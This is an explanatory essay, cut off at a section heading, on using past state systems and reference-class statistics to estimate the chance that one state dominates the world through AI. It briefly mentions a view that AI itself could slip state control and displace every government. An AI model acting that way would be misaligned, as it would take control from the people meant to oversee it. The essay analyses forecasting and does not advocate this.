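# Using historical state systems to estimate the chance that one state dominates the world through AI

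## What the estimate is for, and why the choice of comparison cases decides it

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate the chance that AI will let one state dominate all the others. One way is to count how often one state eventually subdued the rest in past groups of rival states, such as the Greek cities, the kingdoms of ancient China, and the powers of early modern Europe. If this happened in, say, a third of the known cases, then a third is a first guess at the chance that it will happen again, this time through AI.

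The estimate uses ordinary statistical reasoning. A forecaster collects past cases that resemble the new one (the reference class), works out the share in which the outcome occurred (the base rate), and uses that share as the probability for the new case. The arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to decide which past cases resemble the present one and when a state has "subdued the rest".

The comparison cases are state systems, which are groups of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account when planning their own. Ming China and the Inca empire existed in the same century but were not part of the same system, since neither knew of the other.

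Dominance within a system comes in degrees. Under unipolarity, one state is far stronger than any other but does not control the others' foreign policy. The usual example is the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Under hegemony, one state effectively controls the foreign policy of most others, which keep their internal autonomy. In 168 BC, for example, a Roman envoy ordered the Seleucid king Antiochus IV to take his army out of Egypt, and Antiochus withdrew but kept his throne. A universal empire goes further, with one centralised state ruling nearly all the territory and people of the system, as Qin did in China after conquering its last rival in 221 BC.

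States balance against a leading state by arming, forming alliances or copying its methods to stop it from dominating the system. The coalitions against Napoleon did all three. A base rate of hegemony or empire therefore largely reflects how often balancing failed.

The base rate of "dominance" depends heavily on which outcome is counted, even when everyone agrees on the historical facts. In an invented list of thirty past systems, twenty at some point had one state far stronger than any other, twelve had one that controlled the foreign policy of most others, and five had one that ruled nearly everything. The base rate is 67% by the first definition, 40% by the second and 17% by the third.

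### What AI dominance means

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the claim about AI the dominance doctrine and set it out in steps. First, AI systems take over most AI research. Progress then compounds and no longer depends on the number of human experts, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Next, the leader uses its AI to develop military technology such as drone swarms, missile defences, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Finally, it neutralises its opponents with little damage to itself, or threatens to, shuts down their AI programmes, and keeps its position.

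Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, among others for this view. He thought a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a milder version in which a coalition of democracies turns a temporary lead into a lasting one and then bargains from a position of strength.

The doctrine assumes that the state keeps control of its own AI. Holders of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine deny this and expect the AI itself to displace every government. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to automate much human work without giving any state a weapon that beats all others. A frequency taken from past state systems is evidence about the contest between states but not about whether the winner would keep control of its AI, so anyone who uses it has to settle that question separately.

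The most common term for the power a state would gain is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as a level of advantage, technological and otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition covers what a state could do with such an advantage, but not whether any state will gain one. Mateusz separates the theoretical claim that an AI capable of providing this advantage is possible from the practical claim that the United States can build it in present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment.

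Mateusz also warns against inferring control from strength. The United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but in his judgement it failed in all three to get the government it wanted. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off attempts at contact with stone-age weapons. The island is weaker evidence than the three wars, because no industrial state has had much to gain by subduing it, and Mateusz concedes that other factors are at play. The wars show why unipolarity, which describes relative strength, is a poor proxy for domination.

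A second distinction is whether a state's advantage would overcome nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage that an AI-derived "superweapon" might confer. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" on power would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. To gain it, the state would have to remove its rivals' second-strike capability, which is their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. It might do so by tracking submarines through a "transparent ocean", or by building a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first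 strike.

From here on, "AI dominance" means the higher tier with two added conditions. One state must use its superior AI to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear-armed ones, and it must be able to keep doing so. A state that never used its strategic monopoly, or lost it within a year, would not qualify. Neither would a state with only subnuclear dominance.

Hegemony is the closest outcome on the historical scale, because AI dominance requires controlling other states' conduct but not annexing them. However, a past hegemon controlled most other states, not necessarily all. A historian might still record a hegemony if one strong rival held out, but the same situation today would not be AI dominance. Other things being equal, the base rate of hegemony is therefore somewhat too high as an estimate of the chance of AI dominance. Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent is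 a separate and much larger uncertainty.

### One case, many classes

Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that a particular aircraft will crash on its next flight. In this made-up example, airliners in general crash once in five million flights, and this model crashes once in two million. The airline has one crash per ten million flights across all its models, and it has flown this model 40,000 times without a crash. The next flight belongs to all four classes, whose base rates range from zero to one in two million.

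This is the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which to use. John Venn described the problem in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, using the example of whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups, Englishmen of fifty and people with tuberculosis, that die at very different rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem and, in 1949, gave advice that people still follow, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

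The advice rules out the last of the four aircraft classes, because 40,000 flights are too few. Even if the true rate were one crash in 200,000 flights, ten times the rate for the model as a whole, the chance of seeing no crash in 40,000 flights would be about 82%. But the advice does not settle whether to use the model or the airline. Both classes are narrower than "all airliners" and have good statistics, but neither contains the other, and their rates differ by a factor of five. Nor can anyone calculate the rate for the combination from the two separate rates, because the airline may maintain this model unusually well or unusually badly. Reichenbach recognized this problem, and his remedy was to collect more data on the combined class, which is possible with aircraft because one can wait for more flights.

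The imaginary list of thirty systems has the same problem. Its base rate for hegemony is 12 in 30, or 40%. Suppose that in eight of the systems the leading state had a large technical lead, and that six of those eight (75%) ended in hegemony. Suppose also that in ten of the systems rivals could quickly copy whatever the leader did, and that two of those ten (20%) ended in hegemony. A country ahead in AI might have both a large technical lead and rivals who copy quickly. The list may include only one system with both features, or none, and we can't gather more historical cases.

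Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who treat a probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. He goes through the main interpretations of probability. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, and the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence one chooses to state. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, which depends on how one describes the set-up. Subjectivists who require beliefs to respect known frequencies must say which frequencies.

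Subjectivists who ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another avoid the reference class problem, but only by accepting either 5% or 95% as the chance that one state dominates the world through AI. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the resulting number.

Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional, a probability of one thing *given* another. The chance of hegemony given a large technical lead and the chance of hegemony given fast copying can then both be correct, because there is no single underlying figure for them to contradict. This resolves the metaphysical puzzle about which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that the practical puzzle remains, since a person who has to decide something must still pick a condition. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual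 Case* (2023) accepts his result and concludes that the real task is to understand which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's degree of belief.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats a probability as a model's prediction and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, two reference classes amount to two models, which may differ without either being a mistake. This seems a fair redescription, but it helps most when outcomes arrive fast enough to show which model predicts better. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly holds that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that purely statistical tools still cannot solve it for an individual case. AI dominance is an individual case, so forecasters will have no series of similar outcomes to check their estimates against.

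### Why the method works for buildings

Forecasters of construction projects routinely use reference classes to good effect, so their practice shows what conditions the method needs. The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) divided a forecaster's information into singular information, about the case at hand, and distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. People rely heavily on singular information. A planner thinks about late deliveries, strikes and bad weather, judges each unlikely, and concludes that the building will be finished on time. But if twenty independent things could go wrong and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking instead how long such projects usually take, which later writers call the outside view.

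Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how Kahneman learned this from experience, on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had all needed at least seven years. He had not used this information in the estimate he had just made. The team finished after eight years.

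A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use information specific to the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average *m* and moving towards the intuitive estimate *x* only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. This gives *m* + ρ(*x* − *m*), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and ρ for the publisher's predictions is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. If ρ were zero, the forecast would be the class average of 4,000. Nobody has predicted the fates of enough state systems to measure ρ for such predictions.

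Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure, reference class forecasting, which British transport planners adopted in 2004. The forecaster picks a class of past projects "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable", finds the distribution of outcomes in it, and places the new project in that distribution. Cost forecasts in his sample were wrong by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and they had not become more accurate over seventy years. The method works because whatever caused the old overruns was evidently still causing new ones.

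There are also many past projects to use as comparison cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 similar projects and says more is better. The database behind *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) contains over 16,000 projects of 23 types. A generous count gives a few dozen state systems, which would just about meet the minimum if they were as similar to one another as railway projects are.

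Researchers who study large construction projects acknowledge that forecasting from past projects has limits. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says the method cannot be applied to nuclear plants of radically different design. Flyvbjerg grants that an outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology. Fusion power has no past plants, so forecasters combine fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport works into a mixed class, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

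The estimate for AI dominance looks much more like the fusion case than the railway case, because no past state had advanced AI and so the obvious comparison class is empty. Kahneman and Tversky suggested handling such situations by changing the quantity being predicted. The costs of developing two unrelated products may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets often are. Similarly, a forecaster can replace "what will happen when one state leads in AI?" with "how often did one state in a system come to control the rest?", for which there are past cases. The new question leaves out whatever is peculiar to AI. A forecaster who thinks that rivalry between states works much as it always has will readily accept that omission, but one who thinks that AI or nuclear weapons changed how that rivalry works will find the cases almost uninformative.

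### The order of the steps

Because the choice of class can move the answer so far, a forecaster who sees the answers first can, even without meaning to, settle on the class that yields a congenial one. The safeguard is to take the decisions in a fixed order, and to write each down before working out what it does to the result:

1. Fix the outcome (hegemony, say, or universal empire) and the unit of counting, which might be a whole system, a century of a system's life or a single state's bid for control.
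2. Go through the historical record and count.
3. Work out how wide a range of underlying chances so few cases allow.
4. Widen the range again because the cases are not independent. Some systems grew out of others, and states learn from their neighbours.
5. Compare the past systems with the present one, which covers the whole planet and contains several nuclear-armed states.
6. Pick out the precedents in which the leader's advantage most resembled a lead in AI, and see how far their base rate departs from that of the full list.
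7. Combine the results into one estimate, with the weight on each comparison stated.

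## Choosing what to count, and what the historical record then shows

The first step is to choose an outcome and a unit of counting. Depending on these two choices, the base rate of dominance in the record of the ancient Near East can be anywhere from zero to 100%.

### Eighty-one codings of the ancient Near East

In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, Wilkinson collated histories of Egypt, Mesopotamia, Anatolia, Syria and their neighbours and classified the distribution of power among them at ten-year intervals. Each of his 81 classifications, or codings, applies to a single year, not the decade around it. Besides unipolarity, hegemony and empire, he used four labels for less concentrated systems: bipolar (two great powers), tripolar (three), multipolar (more than three) and nonpolar (none).

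He codes a year as hegemonic only if one state claims supremacy and the others, especially former great powers, pay it tribute, placate it or follow its lead. If many states resist or ignore the claim, he codes the year as unipolar.

Multipolarity accounts for 44.4% of the codings, unipolarity for 25.9%, tripolarity for 18.5%, bipolarity for 7.4% and hegemony for 3.7%. Empire and nonpolarity never occur. The only hegemon is Egypt, in 1380, 1370 and 1360 BC.

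If dominance means empire, its base rate in this record is 0%. If it means hegemony or empire, the base rate is 3.7% (3 of 81 codings). If unipolarity also counts, another 21 codings qualify and the base rate is about 30%.

Changing the unit has an even larger effect. This table applies four units to Wilkinson's codings:

| Unit | Unipolarity or stronger | Hegemony or stronger | Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
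| Single years, ten years apart (81) | 24 (30%) | 3 (3.7%) | 0 |
| Centuries with at least one such coding (8) | 6 (75%) | 1 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Rises out of multipolarity (7) | 7 (100%) | 1 (14%) | 0 |
| The whole system (1) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0 |

Each century is a block of ten codings, the first running from 1500 to 1410 BC, and the single coding for 700 BC is left over. A century counts if any of its ten codings qualifies, so the figures for centuries are higher than those for single years.

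The 3.7% is the chance of finding a hegemon in a randomly chosen year. But someone concerned about AI wants to know whether a period of dominance will *begin*. Hegemony began once in Wilkinson's series, and 77 of the ten-year intervals started without a hegemon, so the rate is 1 in 77, or 1.3% per interval. If that rate were constant, the chance of at least one hegemony beginning in a century would be 1 − (76/77)¹⁰, or about 12%. This is more than three times the 3.7% because Egypt's hegemony was short.

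Widely spaced codings give a fair picture of common conditions, but they can also miss a brief one altogether. Coding the Near East only every fifty years, starting in 1500 BC, would give 17 codings and no hegemony among them. The share of unipolar years would barely change, at 5 in 17, or 29%.

Counting bids for dominance seems closest to the question about AI, since a state that leads in AI might be making one. Wilkinson lists seven occasions on which a state rose out of multipolarity to unipolarity or hegemony, two by Egypt, one by the Hittite empire of Hatti and four by Assyria. Only Egypt under Amenhotep III had reached hegemony by the next date Wilkinson coded. But the list leaves out every state that tried to dominate and failed to reach even unipolarity, so one in seven is too high an estimate of the chance that any given bid succeeds. It is a better estimate of how often a state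 that is already far ahead goes on to control the others.

### Hegemony was rare even though balancing failed

Wilkinson's account of the seven rises suggests that a low rate of hegemony does not show that balancing works. When Egypt rose, most other states submitted to it or joined it, which political scientists call bandwagoning. The states in the path of Hatti, and of Assyria on three of its four rises, fought separately and lost. Only Assyria's last rise, under Sargon II, met a timely coalition, and that coalition also lost.

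Coalitions did not bring the leading states down either. Wilkinson examines six occasions on which a leading state lost its position. Twice, Egyptian rulers turned from foreign commitments to domestic affairs. Rebellion weakened Hatti once, and civil war weakened Assyria three times. Multipolarity returned each time, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but the theory attributes its return to coalitions.

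The base rate of hegemony is therefore distinct from the success rate of balancing. Even if rivals fail to stop the leader in AI, that does not mean the leader will control them. In the Near East, most leaders that no coalition could stop still fell short of hegemony, then lost their lead through domestic troubles.

### Eight studies from outside modern Europe

The best-known evidence that hegemony is common comes from *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), whose contributors also published a joint article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). They tested the theory that hegemonies do not form in systems of many states because the others balance against any state that threatens to dominate. Scholars had developed this theory from modern European history, so Kaufman and colleagues looked for evidence elsewhere.

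The eight studies by Kaufman and colleagues range from 900 BC to AD 1900. They cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300. Two of the eight concern Rome, so the number of separate systems is closer to seven. Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony". One explanation they consider is that states leave the burden of resistance to one another.

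Much of the apparent conflict with Wilkinson's 3.7% comes from definitions. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and then ask how much of the system a state controls in this way. They class a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it militarily and politically. They adopted this rule because even Rome had independent neighbours, such as the German tribes and the Parthian empire, and they argue that no system counts as hierarchical if Rome's does not.

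For Wilkinson, hegemony requires submission from the rest of the system, and in particular from former great powers. The study of Assyria covers 900 to 600 BC, and Wilkinson has 21 codings for the first two of those three centuries, of which ten are unipolar and none is hegemonic. In the 730s BC, for example, Assyria took tribute from Tyre and Israel and annexed Damascus, but Urartu's capital withstood a siege and Egypt remained independent. Under a rule requiring control of most of the system, a historian could reasonably call this hegemony. If the four unipolar codings from 740 BC onwards counted as hegemonic, Wilkinson's figure would rise from 3.7% to 8.6%.

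The result also depends on where the series ends. Wilkinson stopped at 700 BC, a date he calls arbitrary, and so just missed Assyria's greatest expansion, including its invasion of Egypt in 671 BC. Kaufman and Wohlforth's study covers that expansion. If Wilkinson's series had included five more codings, all hegemonic, the hegemonic share would have risen to 8 in 86, or 9.3%.

### East Asia and India

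Another of Wilkinson's series runs for almost three thousand years. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, applied the same seven labels to East Asia at 25-year intervals. Adding up his 116 codings gives a much higher share of hegemony and empire than in the Near East:

| Configuration | Near East, 1500–700 BC | East Asia, 1025 BC–AD 1850 |
|---|---|---|
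| Empire | 0% | 10.3% |
| Hegemony | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Unipolarity | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Bipolarity | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Tripolarity | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| Multipolarity | 44.4% | 27.6% |
| Nonpolarity | 0% | 1.7% |

Hegemony and empire together make up about 20% of the East Asian codings, compared with less than 4% in the Near East. Including unipolarity raises the shares to 49% and 30%. The same scholar coded both regions with the same labels, so differences between scholars' definitions cannot explain the gap. The regions may really have differed, or the East Asian series may be long enough to include more of the rare outcomes.

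Wilkinson concludes that no configuration predominates in East Asia or in India, where his series runs from 550 BC to AD 1800. He finds no support in either region for the view that multipolarity, hegemony or empire is the normal condition of a state system. In each region, one configuration or another persisted for long periods.

The East Asian series also overlaps with David Kang's chapter in the book by Kaufman and colleagues. Kang describes a stable hierarchy centred on China from 1300 to 1900. Wilkinson has 23 codings between 1300 and 1850. Seven (30%) are hegemonic or imperial and another thirteen are unipolar, so 87% are unipolar or stronger. Both scholars see China as far stronger than its neighbours for most of the period. Whether the region counts as an example of hegemony depends on how many independent neighbours the definition allows a hegemon to have.

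### Europe and the sea powers

Modern Europe is the standard counterexample. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise their earlier research, which found that European great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe. They did not do so against weaker leading land powers, or against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world.

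In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that over the last five centuries, balancing coalitions were common in Europe but much rarer in the global maritime system. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

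The same centuries, and many of the same states, therefore support opposite conclusions about how common balancing is. But the lack of coalitions against the leading sea power doesn't show that it dominated. Nineteenth-century Britain had the strongest navy in the world and still did not control the foreign policy of Russia or Prussia. The maritime evidence shows how states react to a leader, and to estimate a base rate of hegemony we also need to know how much the leader could make them do.

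How much weight Europe gets depends on whether we count state systems or bids for dominance. Suppose all seven systems in the book by Kaufman and colleagues ended in hegemony. Adding Europe as an eighth system that did not gives a base rate of 7 in 8, or 88%. But a conventional list of Europe's failed bids would include five, those of the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in each world war. With one success in each of the other seven systems, counting bids gives 7 in 12, or 58%. Including the failed bids in those systems would lower the figure further.

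*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they provide strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the "normal condition" of international relations. It also separated theories of *balancing*, which concern what states do, from theories of *power balances*, which concern how power ends up distributed. Nexon's blog post on the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), said that a weak version of balance-of-power theory may survive, but only by separating balancing behaviour from the predicted outcome. Wilkinson's Near East and the maritime system both support treating behaviour and outcome separately.

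Nexon's conclusion that "balance is not the normal condition" still does not give a base rate, because it is compatible with hegemony in 20% of years or in 80%.

### How cases get into the sample

Kaufman and colleagues had a good reason to look outside Europe. A few clear counterexamples, however they were found, can refute the claim that hegemonies never form in systems of many states. But estimating how often hegemonies form requires either every case or a selection that does not favour one outcome. The eight studies do not meet this requirement because they were chosen to balance a literature about Europe. Europe by itself does not meet it either, because the theory was based on European cases.

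The choice of dates can favour an outcome even when the choice of region does not. The book's study of India runs from about 600 BC to the death of Ashoka in 232 BC. His Maurya empire ruled most of the subcontinent and broke up within about fifty years of his death. These dates are sensible for explaining how an empire arose, but they leave out most of the long periods when India was not under one ruler. An estimate of how much of the time India was under one ruler needs those periods, and Wilkinson's series includes them.

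The start date of the East Asian series has a similar effect. Wilkinson began in 1025 BC because by then the Zhou dynasty was established as hegemon and the chronology was usable. Eight of his eleven hegemonic codings fall in the first two centuries, all under the Zhou. Starting in 825 BC instead would lower the combined share of hegemony and empire from 20% to 14%.

Those eight codings also depend on where the system's boundary lies. For the period of Zhou hegemony, Wilkinson treats the Yellow River basin as the system and leaves out the Yangtze basin. He thinks the state of Chu was probably the hegemon of a separate Yangtze system, which became linked to the northern one only in the eighth century BC. A historian who judged that the two were linked before then would have to count Chu as a state Zhou did not control, and might well code those years as bipolar.

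Drawing a boundary more narrowly can also create a hegemony. In 1550, Korea and both of Vietnam's rival governments were vassals of Ming China. The Mongol ruler Altan Khan was independent and hostile, as was the khanate of Kashgaria to the west. Wilkinson includes all of these states in the system and codes the year as unipolar. If the system consisted only of China, Korea and Vietnam, Ming China would be a hegemon.

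Even the word "hegemon" can mislead someone who compiles a list from secondary works. Historians often use it for the leaders of the northern alliance that opposed Chu from the seventh century BC. Wilkinson points out that none of these leaders controlled the whole system. They called meetings, arbitrated disputes and led interventions, but Chu remained a rival throughout. Wilkinson codes the period as bipolar or multipolar.

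Who wrote the records can also bias the codings. For the Near East, Wilkinson notes that the most detailed sources are often the inscriptions of boastful conquerors such as Ramses II and Shalmaneser III. A ruler who recorded a gift from a distant king as tribute makes his state look more like a hegemon than it was. Gaps in the records can have a similar effect. When Elam, a kingdom in what is now south-western Iran, disappears from its own histories and its neighbours', Wilkinson stops counting it as a great power. This is reasonable, but if Elam was still strong and the records are lost, the codings for those years show too few great powers.

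These errors mostly exaggerate the concentration of power, although widely spaced codings can understate it. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, creating the most famous universal empire in Chinese history, which lasted until 206 BC. This empire does not appear in Wilkinson's series because he codes 225 BC as hegemonic and 200 BC as bipolar, with no coding in between.

### Which counts correspond to AI dominance

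Wilkinson's category of hegemony requires former great powers to submit, so it matches AI dominance more closely than the looser definition used by Kaufman and colleagues. His category of empire also fits, but unipolarity does not. Counting unipolar years as dominance would multiply the Near Eastern base rate by eight, and most of the added cases would be states that others successfully defied.

A forecast of AI dominance also concerns whether it begins within a stated period, so it is natural to count beginnings per century. The Near Eastern series gives about 12%. In East Asia, hegemony or empire began in 11 of the 93 intervals that started without either. At a constant rate, this gives 1 − (82/93)⁴, or about 40% per century. Three of the 11 beginnings belong to the same Manchu dynasty, whose hold on its neighbours tightened and loosened, so 40% overstates how often a new state came to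 dominate. The calculation also ignores the dependence between successive codings, which needs separate treatment.

Dominance through AI must also last to count. Of the eleven beginnings in East Asia, only two, under the Han dynasty from 50 BC and the Mongols from AD 1300, were followed by hegemony or empire at the next coding, 25 years later. The Zhou hegemony lasted far longer, but it began before the series did. The last of the eleven came in 1850, when the series ends, so it has no later coding. Two lasting cases in about 27 centuries is roughly 7% per century, less than a fifth of the rate without the requirement to last.

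The 25-year threshold comes only from the spacing of Wilkinson's data, not from the definition of AI dominance. Qin's fifteen years of rule would fall short of it, even though Qin had abolished every rival state and the rulers of those states would have considered fifteen years long enough to count as dominance.

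## How much a few dozen cases can say

A small number of cases gives only a rough estimate of the chance of dominance. If each of six systems had a 50% chance of being dominated by one state, there would still be about an 11% chance that only one or none of them was, and a historian who counted the results would think dominance rare. This calculation assumes for now that the systems are independent. Some of them grew out of others, and allowing for that widens every range that follows.

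### From a count to a range

The usual tool is the beta-binomial calculation, which assumes that every system has the same unknown chance *p* of dominance. The data are *k* dominated systems out of *n*. Before looking at the data, the forecaster describes which values of *p* seem plausible, using a curve from the beta family, Beta(*a*, *b*), called the prior. Combining the prior with the data gives a new curve, Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). Its mean, (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), is the probability that the next system will end in dominance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) interprets the prior as a set of imaginary past cases, with *a* occurrences in *a* + *b* trials.

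Two priors are standard for adding as little as possible to the data. The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1 and makes every value of *p* equally plausible. It adds two imaginary systems, one dominated and one not, so the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Jeffreys' prior has *a* = *b* = 0.5 and puts more weight on values of *p* near zero and one. It adds half a system of each kind, so the estimate is (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

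In an invented list of 24 systems, 12 of which ended with one state dominant, both priors give an estimate of 50%. With Jeffreys' prior, the 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, runs from about 31% to 69%. If the list had only six systems and three ended in dominance, the estimate would still be 50%, but the interval would run from about 17% to 83%.

The probability that the next system will be dominated is 50% regardless of the interval's width, but a wider interval means that new evidence would change that probability more. One more dominated system would raise it to 52% with the longer list and to 56% with the shorter one.

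Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Jeffreys' interval or the similar Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer. They found that the formula in most textbooks performs badly. With 12 cases and a true chance of 50%, its "95%" interval contains the true chance only 85% of the time. If none of seven systems ended in dominance, the textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, showing no uncertainty at all, while Jeffreys' interval would run from 0% to 29%.

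The same calculation applies to the real counts of past dominance. One of Wilkinson's seven rises in the ancient Near East reached hegemony, which gives an interval from about 2% to 50%. Assuming that all seven systems in the book by Kaufman and colleagues ended in hegemony and that Europe did not, the count is 7 in 8 and the interval is 55% to 99%. The intervals are wide but do not overlap. The two counts use different definitions and units, and those choices matter more here than the small samples.

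### A single global system

Only one state system has ever covered the whole planet, and no state has yet dominated it. Counting it as a completed case gives 0 in 1. The estimated chance of dominance is then 33% with the uniform prior and 25% with Jeffreys' prior. Both priors start at 50%, so the imaginary cases account for much of either estimate. A prior with *a* = *b* = 0.1 also starts at 50%, but it gives 8% after the same observation.

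Medical statisticians often face this difficulty when they estimate the risk of something that has not happened yet. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials without an event, symmetric priors of this kind put the upper 95% limit anywhere from just above zero to 24%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, give one reason to prefer the uniform prior. It is one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of thumb that the upper limit after *n* trials without an event is 3/*n*. But that rule is an approximation for large *n*, and for a single case it gives an impossible upper limit of 300%.

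Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on the forecaster's actual beliefs. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of thumb, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A doctor who expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and gave that belief the weight of about 28 patients, would put the risk at 0.02%. Similarly, a forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance of one state dominating the global system, and gave that belief the weight of ten cases, would lower the estimate only to 9% after seeing one undominated world. The estimate would still depend mostly on the initial 10%, so any disagreement would be about where that figure came from.

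They also warn against choosing a high figure to be on the safe side. Their interest began when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the mean, which is the right figure for a single new case, gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious choice understated the danger. Overestimating the chance of AI dominance has a similar drawback. It may look prudent to a government that fears a rival's lead, but it also makes racing for the lead look more rewarding.

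### Closer resemblance, fewer cases

If we count only cases that closely resemble the present, only the global system remains. The table narrows the invented list of 24 systems in steps, using Jeffreys' prior throughout. Until only one system is left, half the systems at each step ended in dominance, so that changes in the interval's width reflect only the number of cases.

| Systems kept | Number | Dominated | Estimate | 95% interval |
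|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 12 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Those that lasted past AD 1000 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 24–76% |
| Of these, those whose armies had firearms | 6 | 3 | 50% | 17–83% |
| Of these, those spanning several continents | 2 | 1 | 50% | 6–94% |
| Of these, those covering the planet | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0–85% |
| Of these, those in which AI has already decided the contest | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0–100% |

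Each restriction is easy to justify, since firearms changed how states fight and size affects how far a leader can project force. But no cases remain after the last step, so the 50% there comes entirely from the prior. That figure looks the same as the one in the top row, so an estimate should always be reported with its number of cases.

Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, argues that the aim of using a narrow reference class conflicts with the aim of getting a precise estimate. Using a broader class is often a poor solution. He notes that in personalised medicine, even the narrowest class with reliable statistics is often too broad to be useful for diagnosis.

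Wallmann criticises Kyburg and Teng's rule for choosing between a broad class and a narrower one inside it. Under the rule, the forecaster uses the class with the tighter interval if one interval contains the other, and the narrower class otherwise. In the invented list, the interval for the twelve later systems (24–76%) contains the interval for all 24 (31–69%), so the forecaster uses the full list. Now suppose that five of the later systems ended in dominance instead of six, and that one more of the earlier systems did, so the total is still 12. The later systems' interval becomes 18.0–68.8%, which no longer contains the full list's interval because that interval extends to 69.0%. The forecaster now uses the later systems, and the lower limit drops from 31% to 18% because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points between the upper limits.

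Wallmann also objects that the rule ignores where in an interval the true value probably lies. He borrows an example in which 51% of the balls a company orders for its urns are red, but the share for its Taiwan division is known only to be between 1% and 52%. For an urn from Taiwan the rule gives 51%, which makes red the better bet, although black balls would be the majority across almost all of the division's range. A better method would adjust the broad class's figure towards the narrow class's by an amount that depends on how much evidence the narrow class contains.

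### Exchangeability

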